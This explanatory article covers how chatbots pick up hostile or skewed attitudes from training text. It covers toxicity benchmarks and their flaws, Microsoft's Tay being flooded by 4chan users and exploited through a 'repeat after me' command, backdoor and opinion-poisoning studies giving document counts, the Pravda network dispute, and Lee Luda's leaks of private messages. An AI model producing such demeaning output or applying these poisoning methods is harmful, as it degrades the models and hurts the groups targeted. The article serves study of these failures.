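# Chatbots trained on unfiltered human conversation and the skewed values they may acquire

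## How a chatbot picks up attitudes from the text it learns from

Nearly all recent chatbots run on language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of text and which write replies by doing this repeatedly. The training text comes mostly from the web, and some of the people who wrote it were insulting strangers or cheering their own side against another. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it. Microsoft's Tay posted abuse in 2016 after hostile users taught it to, and in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok copied the posts around it.

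A chatbot has skewed values if its output consistently demeans, favours or sides with some people or courses of action when its makers did not intend this. For example, it might complete sentences about one nationality with insults far more often than sentences about another. A single rude reply is not enough. Because the definition covers only output, anyone can test for skewed values by sampling many replies and counting. The definition leaves open whether the chatbot believes anything.

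### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that this token would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is large when the model gave nearly all the probability to other tokens.

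Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that open with the same phrase about some group. Seventy continue with something hostile and 30 with something friendly. The opening is identical each time, so the model has to settle on one probability, q, for a hostile continuation. Its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

and this is smallest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61. A model that split its bets evenly would score 0.69, and one that put 90% on hostility would score 0.76. Training pushes the prediction towards 70%, and a program that picks its words in proportion to these probabilities will then continue the phrase with hostility about seven times in ten.

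Filtering the text lowers the predicted chance of hostility less than one might expect. If a filter removes 80% of the 70 hostile passages, 14 remain alongside the 30 friendly ones, and the best prediction falls to 14/44, or about 32%. To lower it to 10%, the filter would have to remove more than 95% of the hostile passages. If the filter that removes 80% also deletes half of the friendly passages because they mention the group, the figure rises back to 48%.

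Real models only approximate these frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training as an attempt to match the distribution of a body of text, and notes that a perfect match would need an impossibly large amount of it. Still, a model can't achieve a low loss by skipping the ugly part of the distribution. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that log loss measures coverage, so a model must spread its probability over as much of the reference text as it can. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect a fairly close match. If a model puts 70% on its favoured answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from the answer would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy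 improvement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested models of many sizes on four sets of questions and found that models with no later training matched the real frequencies well when they answered directly.

Sentences about "we" and "they" show attitudes more directly than quiz answers do. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) collected sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from four large collections of web text. The odds of a positive sentence were 1.68 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 1.69 times as high after "They are". When base models, which have had only the first stage of training, completed the same two openings, the ratios were 1.93 and 2.15. Most of the 56 models in the study were statistically indistinguishable from the human text. The models' bias is therefore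 about as large as the bias in their source text, perhaps somewhat larger.

### Where an attitude can enter

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The result is called the base model. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, including fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) and training on human ratings. Some developers also continue next-word training on a finished model with new text, which is called continual pretraining. A model can pick up attitudes at any of these stages, and in two ways that involve no training.

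| Route | Where the attitude sits | Does it outlast the conversation? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The weights | Yes, for every user | The developer, by retraining or by later training that suppresses it |
| Fine-tuning text | The weights | Yes, for every user of that version | Whoever did the fine-tuning, by going back to the earlier copy |
| A stored bank of human replies | A database beside the model | Yes, until someone deletes the line | The operator, without retraining |
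| User feedback after release | The weights, from the next update on | Yes | The developer, by restoring an older version |
| Text read in context | The text in front of the model | No, unless the system saves it or fetches it again | The operator, by changing what the model reads; often the user, by starting afresh |

The effects of pretraining text are the hardest to remove, because the influence of any one passage is spread across the model's weights and no one can simply delete it. If a company has published the weights, old copies also stay in circulation whatever the company does next.

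Fine-tuning uses far less text but can still change a model substantially. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three families of models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". Fine-tuning raised that ratio to 6.5. In a follow-up with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they removed half of the tweets that were hostile to "them", or half of those that praised "us", and the bias barely fell. Removing all of both kinds reduced it to about the level of the original model or below.

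Some chatbots search a bank of messages that people once wrote and return the one that fits best, so if they pick a hostile message, they repeat it word for word. Companies may also train a chatbot after release on users' ratings and conversations. This training reinforces whatever users said or rewarded, and a determined group can exploit that.

Context is the text a model reads while answering, including earlier messages, retrieved posts, and the system prompt (instructions that an operator places before every conversation). Context doesn't change the model's weights, but it can strongly affect what the model writes because every prediction depends on the words before it. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used this effect to build the dataset in *ToxiGen*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a handful of sentences about a minority group, either harmless ones from blogs and news articles or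 demeaning ones from hate forums and Reddit, and GPT-3 produced more of the same kind. They collected over 135,000 statements of each kind this way, without training GPT-3 further.

### Conversation as training text

Online conversation is an unrepresentative sample of what people think. People who read but never post leave no text, and popularity then determines much of what a developer collects. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Its compilers collected only web pages linked in Reddit posts that had a score of at least 3 from other users' votes. Reddit's users skew male, so the votes that decided which pages were included came from an unrepresentative part of the public. The same study traced at least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's actual training text to links on r/The_Donald,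 a forum to which Reddit later restricted access.

Hostile posts also attract more activity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this effect. Toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have larger and deeper reply trees than civil ones. Animosity towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter. People spent less time on the sites when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

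Hostile posts have a disproportionate influence on the training text if they draw more replies than calm ones. Suppose 10 of 100 opening posts are hostile, and each hostile post draws three replies while each calm post draws one. Then 30 of the 120 replies, or a quarter of the examples a model could learn from, are responses to hostile posts. People in a quarrel usually answer an insult with another insult, an exchange rarely found in an encyclopedia, so a model trained on conversation would learn that the most likely reply to abuse is more abuse.

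### How researchers score toxicity

Toxicity means rude, hateful or threatening language. Researchers have mostly measured it with Perspective API, a tool that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people are likely to leave the discussion. The tool gives a short text a score from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly count anything above 0.5 as toxic.

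Gehman and colleagues built the best-known test of how often language models produce toxic text. They cut 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText in half, gave the first halves to each model as prompts, had it write 25 continuations of each, and recorded how often at least one was toxic. For harmless prompts, the figure was 60% for GPT-1, 48% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3. For toxic prompts, it was close to 90% for all three. These figures are much higher than the rate for a single continuation, since a chance of less than 3% on each try is enough to give a 48% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries.

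The study also produced good early evidence that the text itself is responsible. More next-word training on non-toxic documents lowered GPT-2's figure for harmless prompts from 48% to 23%, while more training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. Yet Perspective rated only 4.3% of the pages in GPT-2's original training text as toxic, and 2.1% of those in the open imitation of that text.

*ToxiGen* contains 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Half the statements are demeaning and half are harmless, and 98.2% contain no slur or swearword, so the hostility is mostly implicit. Researchers use the statements to test classifiers and to prompt language models to see whether they will produce similar text.

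Toxicity scores have serious weaknesses, and Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, list many of them:

- The tool sees a text without its speaker, target or setting. It has scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and it over-flags African-American English.
- Hostility in polite words often slips through, and so does hostility in other languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 where the English equivalent scored 0.97.
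- Developers have used Perspective to filter training text, and researchers have then used it to grade the resulting models, so its blind spots escape notice at both ends.

In one dataset that Hartvigsen and colleagues cite, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic posts. A classifier trained on such data raises false alarms because it learns to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The same learned association leads a language model to continue the mention with abuse.

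Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real forum. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right for the balanced set, the evidence favours "toxic" by nine to one. In a forum where one comment in 50 is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16% rather than 90%. However, Gehman and colleagues checked 100 web documents by hand and found 88% agreement with the tool, falling to 80% on text that GPT-2 had written.

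Perspective's scoring also changed over time. In 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran the 2020 prompts through it again for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number of prompts rated toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, though the text was identical, because Jigsaw had retrained the tool in the meantime. When they rescored the output of 37 models on a public leaderboard, one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. No one will be able to repeat such a check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

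### What post-training changes

The 2020 results are also dated because GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models, and people now mostly use models that have gone through post-training. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward the answers that raters prefer. The goal is no longer the most common continuation, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that this training breaks the model's match with real frequencies.

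Post-training reduces the toxicity a model picks up from its training text, but it clearly helps least when the context is already hostile. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. On harmless prompts, toxicity in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20% to 2.6%. On toxic prompts, it fell only from 99% to 63%, and in Mistral 7B from 99.5% to 79%. The paper describes these percentages sometimes as a frequency and sometimes as an average score, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the levels. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports similar evidence, with four small post-trained models giving toxic output on 34% to 40% of prompts from *ToxiGen*.

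One explanation is that the old tendency is still there. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested mixing posts from the forum 4chan into pretraining data, cites earlier findings that post-training bypasses the mechanisms behind toxic output without unlearning them. If so, more training could bring the tendency back, even training that has nothing to do with hostility. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports one such case, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to trivia questions. They tried sets of 10 to 1,000 examples, and the output was most toxic after 800, with an average Perspective score of 0.24.

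Ordinary product development can have a similar effect. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after developers trained them further to reason step by step. When the extra training consisted of worked examples of reasoning, the average toxicity score on 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 set rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. Those models still scored 40.9% with a system prompt that forbade toxic language. Training that rewarded good reasoning did less damage, with a score of 31.4% under a neutral system prompt.

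Developers may not notice such a slide if they do not measure it. Kini and colleagues report that the documents accompanying OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 contain no toxicity evaluation. Laboratories do test in other ways. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from people it had asked to provoke bad behaviour, and reported that its responses were safer than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests mainly measure whether a model helps with something harmful, but a model can refuse every such request and still speak worse of one group than of another.

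## Microsoft's Tay, 2016: a chatbot taught by hostile users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company designed the chatbot to talk like a teenage girl and to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Its Twitter biography said it would become smarter as more people talked to it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016). Microsoft said Tay's main source was public data that its developers had anonymised and filtered. Staff also wrote material for it, and Hobson notes that they included improvisational comedians.

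Hostile users found Tay within hours. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* describes a post on the forum 4chan that linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and defended Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Zeus News. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to check before they appeared.

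Microsoft's early statements gave different causes for Tay's behaviour. In one, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), the company said some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns". In another, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

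Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally released Tay on Twitter again while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted some tweets about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down a second time.

### What Tay repeated and what it composed

Many of Tay's worst tweets were copied from users. Anyone could make Tay post a sentence under its own name by writing "repeat after me" before it. Such tweets are evidence about the users and don't show that the chatbot had skewed values. They still did damage, because in a screenshot they looked the same as tweets Tay had composed.

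Tay posted other tweets without being given the repeat command. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered "It was made up" with a clapping emoji. Another reply linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who wrote the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), blamed the repeat command for the worst tweets. But he found the Gervais thread in Google's cache and accepted that Tay had generated this reply itself. He thought it looked like a typical machine-written sentence drawn from a large body of text.

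Tay may have learned its hostile replies from users after launch. It may also have learned them earlier from public training data, since filtering always leaves some hostile text behind, or reused words from earlier in the same conversation. An investigator would need the complete timestamped log to tell which. If Tay learned from users after launch, hostile answers to ordinary questions should have become more common by the hour, and their wording should match earlier messages from other people. A widely shared tweet showed Tay going from "humans are super cool" to Nazism in under 24 hours, but it relied on screenshots of a few of Tay's 96,000 tweets.

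Microsoft has published no such log. Statt notes in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in any detail. Nor has the company said whether conversations changed Tay's later replies during those 16 hours, or how quickly. One of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay made it smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016). This could mean that Tay adapted to each person separately, in which case one user's abuse would have had little effect on what others saw.

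Outsiders have tried to infer how Tay worked. Thomas argued that it ran partly on ALICE, an old open-source chatbot that answers from hand-written rules, or on something similar. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* endorses his argument and concludes that the repeat command was a leftover rule that better testing would have caught. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

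### A coordinated attack or a bad design

If Lee's explanation is complete, Microsoft could have deleted one command and released Tay again. But deleting the command would only have slowed Tay's decline if a chatbot that learns from anyone will learn abuse whenever enough abusive people talk to it.

Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE later compiled a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, the Adversarial Threat Matrix. Its *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, which means planting text where a system will learn from it. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data and users exploited this. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a version of the entry, adds that attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset. By that account, a slur that Tay repeated did harm first as a public tweet and then as a training example. Neither entry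 gives any measurements.

The attack clearly explains the copied tweets, since reporters could see the command in the threads, but it doesn't explain the answer about the Holocaust. The evidence that users taught Tay to give that answer is circumstantial. Microsoft never brought Tay back, which suggests that removing one command wouldn't have been enough, although embarrassment may also have been the reason.

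In his apology, Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. XiaoIce had caused no comparable scandal. If learning from the public were enough to ruin a chatbot, one might expect XiaoIce to have failed first, because it had been running for two years with that many users.

However, the two chatbots had different audiences. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that young Chinese people messaged XiaoIce on their phones when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you". Tay's replies were public posts, so anyone who provoked a shocking one had an audience. An offensive reply in a private chat would normally reach only one person, so trolls have less reason to provoke one and outsiders are less likely to hear about it. XiaoIce may therefore have given offensive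 replies more often than its reputation suggests.

Censorship also differed. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese state fills the web with its own text while censors remove criticism. Any text XiaoIce learned from had probably passed through those controls, and its users had reason to watch what they wrote. Microsoft has not disclosed how closely staff moderated XiaoIce or how much it learned from users. XiaoIce is good evidence that a popular chatbot need not end up like Tay, but we can't tell whether the platform, the censorship, the moderation or the absence of an organised attack made the difference.

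### Planting text for later models

Some developers have since tried training methods that give less weight to input from trolls. But most large models learn mainly from text that developers collected in advance, so a hostile group can try to influence them by publishing text and waiting for developers to collect it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text an attacker needs to create a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until a trigger phrase appears and then makes it do what the attacker intended. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents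 that paired the trigger with gibberish, to make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for that model. In fine-tuning, too, a given number of poisoned examples remained about as effective when Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

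Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training, so the study does not show that anyone can corrupt a finished chatbot with 250 web pages. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to planted text depends on model size and how far training has progressed, so the number of documents needed may be less constant than the 2025 paper's title suggests.

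A backdoor is also much easier to plant than an opinion. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the planted documents supply nearly all the evidence about what follows it. An attacker who wants to change how a model describes a well-known group has to compete with everything else written about that group. Obscure topics are therefore far more exposed than familiar ones. Suppose 100,000 passages open with the same phrase and 30% of them continue with hostility. Adding 250 hostile passages raises the predicted chance of hostility from 30% to only 30.2%. If just 100 such passages exist, the same 250 raise it to 80%.

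Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested planted opinions directly. They first estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in training text, using simulated comments to avoid interfering with real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the training collection they studied.

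They then trained models on text containing invented comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tested them on new questions about the same companies. When the invented comments made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. Fine-tuning both into assistants cut the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. For the smallest model, the difference fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

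Encouragingly, larger models lost more of the planted preference in ordinary post-training. But 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and if post-training only suppresses a tendency, later training might revive it. Some cleaning steps also work badly against opinions. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the planted text, as some developers do with web pages before training. This removed the gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

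### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant text for chatbots. Its roughly 150 pro-Kremlin websites republish claims from Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded from this that the articles were probably meant for AI models, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming".

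NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, assuming the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of 450 answers, rebutted them in 48% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

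The headline figure includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning, and a third of the prompts came from the persona that was trying to get misinformation. The link to Pravda is also weaker than the title implies. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim but only 56 linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 of the false answers showed no visible connection to the network, partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources.

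Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned it, but six of them repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no.

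They argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly poor ones. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations. All 34 citations came from narrow questions about claims that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Microsoft's Copilot made 28 of them and xAI's Grok-2 made six. Google's Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. The network therefore can't be the visible source of most of the errors.

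In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, accepts that the failures cluster in data voids but argues that propagandists exploit them. Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen who had supposedly died in a Russian strike, and several chatbots repeated the story because almost nothing else existed under that name. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic. This objection is not strong, because a network that publishes millions of articles on all sorts of topics will fill many gaps without aiming at them. Data voids explain which questions chatbots get wrong, but they don't show whether the network targets those gaps deliberately.

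A later audit, which also asked narrow questions, found more failures than Alyukov and colleagues did. Researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from articles by a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group, and questioned five models about them in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected or debunked it. OpenAI replied that the study had used a retired model available only to developers.

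None of these audits can show that propaganda changed a model's weights, because a chatbot that searches the web may have retrieved the page while answering. An operator can prevent such retrieval by blocking the site, at least for a while. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but were repeating the same stories from other propaganda sites.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether any model had absorbed them, because the large Meta model it used had learned from text only up to December 2023. That model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster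 RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But the same test failed with another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so being in the archive does not guarantee an effect on the model. Reciting an article from its first sentence also doesn't show that the model would repeat the article's claims when asked a question.

Waight and colleagues have stronger evidence that state-directed text can change a model's answers. They gave Meta's Llama 2 13B further next-word training on government-scripted articles from Chinese newspapers. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. The model had seen little Chinese beforehand, which probably made its answers easier to change. The researchers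 stress that a government that publishes freely available text for its own citizens will influence models even if nobody intends it. Models are most exposed in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a 2026 dataset of state media articles, puts the state-media share of web data in Uyghur at 17.8%.

Developers can remove known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions and knew of no earlier model built that way. Blocking these sites does not remove copies of their text on other sites. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the documents in a large Chinese training collection shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked only such sites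 would have missed the other 88%.

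## Lee Luda, 2020–2021: a chatbot built from private messages

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, answered with messages that people had sent privately, mostly to their partners, without knowing that a chatbot would use them. Within weeks of its release, it was insulting lesbians, Black people and disabled people, without anyone having to plant hostile text.

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* reported that Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Other counts differ, probably because they are running totals from different days. Moon's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* (2021) gave 320,000 while the service was still running. The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute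 over data collection* (2021) said Luda "instantly drew" 400,000, which looks like an early count that the newspaper repeated later in January. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later put the final total at 820,000.

Scatter Lab announced on 11 January 2021 that it was suspending the service, and apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks, according to Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* ("Iruda" is another spelling of the name). Some accounts date the suspension to 12 January.

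### How Luda chose its replies

The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Science of Love and Text At. People uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and the software estimated how much affection the other person felt. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, an average of nearly 16,000 each. The other people in these conversations may never have heard of the apps.

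Scatter Lab trained a language model on these messages to judge which reply suits which conversation, and it put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a reply bank. Yoon (2023), in *이루다 Overview*, a set of slides from Hanyang University, describes how the two worked together. The software first searched the bank for messages whose meaning suited the conversation so far. It then ranked those candidates, and Luda sent the top-ranked one. Scatter Lab had tuned the ranking on replies that people had labelled for how sensible and specific they were, and a contemptuous reply could meet both criteria.

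The regulator found that Luda selected one of the stored messages each time, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* and Park's *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021). Some press reports gave the impression that it composed its own sentences in the style of young couples. In an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), Kim promised that the next version would say only "completely new sentences". Asked whether the old Luda had repeated its database word for word, he did not deny it and talked about the removal of personal details.

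So people had typed every sentence that Luda took from the bank, but they had not necessarily insulted anyone. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that, according to the company, the bank held separate sentences without the conversations around them. Someone may have written "I really hate it, it's disgusting" about an insect. If Luda sent that line in answer to a question about lesbians, the contempt came from how the model matched replies to questions, which it had learned from billions of real exchanges. Deleting the line would achieve little, because a model that has learned to match a group with disgust will pick the next most suitable line.

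Luda's copying of stored messages put privacy at risk because a name or address left in a message could reach a stranger exactly as its author had typed it. Moon reported that when a user asked Luda for its home address, it sent someone else's. Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations* describes users who saw real names and detailed addresses, and others who said that Luda took on an ex-partner's tone when they mentioned a pet name.

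Scatter Lab replied that it had deleted names, numbers and English text. It admitted to Yonhap that its filters had missed some names (*Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection*, 2021). The regulator found that the company had made no such deletions in the 9.4 billion training messages. The company may have been describing only the smaller reply bank, but Park reports that the regulator also faulted it for not pseudonymising that bank.

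### Why the keyword filter missed the insults

When users asked about lesbians, Luda called them creepy and disgusting. It also said Black people looked creepy. Asked about being disabled, it gave an answer that Moon translates as "I'd rather die" and Bu as "They inevitably have to die". Korean sentences often leave out the subject, so English readers can't be sure whether the answer referred to Luda itself or condemned others.

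Scatter Lab had tried to prevent such remarks. Kim told Chea that about 2,000 people tested Luda for roughly six months before the launch, and that staff banned biased and violent keywords that they found in those conversations. He conceded that this was too small a sample for a service that 820,000 people went on to use. If one user in 10,000 would provoke a particular offensive exchange, there is an 82% chance that none of 2,000 testers would encounter it, but about 80 of the later users would.

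More testers would not have solved the problem, because people often express contempt in private conversation without using any word that a filter could ban. In *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, Go, Nam and Song (2022) searched about 1.4 million words of ordinary Korean messenger chats collected by South Korea's national language institute. They found 2,769 swearwords and similar insults, nearly all single words. They also found 172 hateful or discriminatory expressions, which averaged almost eight words and often ran across several messages. In one exchange, someone warns a friend never to go to China. When the friend asks why, the first person answers that it is really dirty, without naming the country again.

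Luda's remarks had the same structure. The user's question contained the word "lesbian", and Luda's reply expressed disgust without repeating it. Banning the word "disgusting" would also have blocked complaints about food, and banning "lesbian" would have stopped Luda from saying anything friendly about lesbians.

None of the 172 expressions was aimed at the person reading it. Go and colleagues suggest that friends of similar age, sex and background feel little need to hold back about outsiders, and often don't notice that they are being offensive. Remarks about nationality and race took up the most words, followed by remarks about gender. The expressions were rare, appearing about once every 8,100 words. But if Luda's 100 million stored messages averaged four words and contained such expressions at the same rate, they included around 49,000 of them before any cleaning. Yoon says that Scatter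 Lab removed duplicates, poor replies and those that didn't fit the persona, a process that would have removed some offensive expressions only by accident.

### Whether users steered Luda

Scatter Lab at first put much of the blame on how people used Luda. Kim wrote on the company's blog on 8 January that he had expected users to abuse the chatbot and that no keyword filter could stop every inappropriate conversation. In August he told Chea that there were many ways to get an AI to make discriminatory remarks.

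The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) describes forum posts that explained how to turn Luda into a "sex slave", and people boasted online that they had trained it to talk that way. Luda chose each reply using up to ten earlier turns, so a hostile user could push it towards hostile lines within a conversation. The screenshots that circulated rarely showed those earlier turns.

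But Kim also said that Luda was not another Tay, because it did not immediately learn from its conversations with users. If he was right, trolls could not have taught Luda to insult lesbians in its conversations with other people. Users who steered a conversation could only change which stored sentence Luda sent, and the reported questions about lesbians and Black people were simple ones that a curious teenager might ask. The confusion has lasted, and Go and colleagues' introduction still lists Luda beside Tay as a chatbot that learned abuse from its users.

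Kim went further, telling Chea that 19 of the roughly 20 screenshots that caused controversy were "either manipulated or mosaics". He was answering a question about privacy, so he may have meant the alleged leaks rather than the insults. Either way, the company had already apologised for the discriminatory remarks, so it probably did not think users had invented them all.

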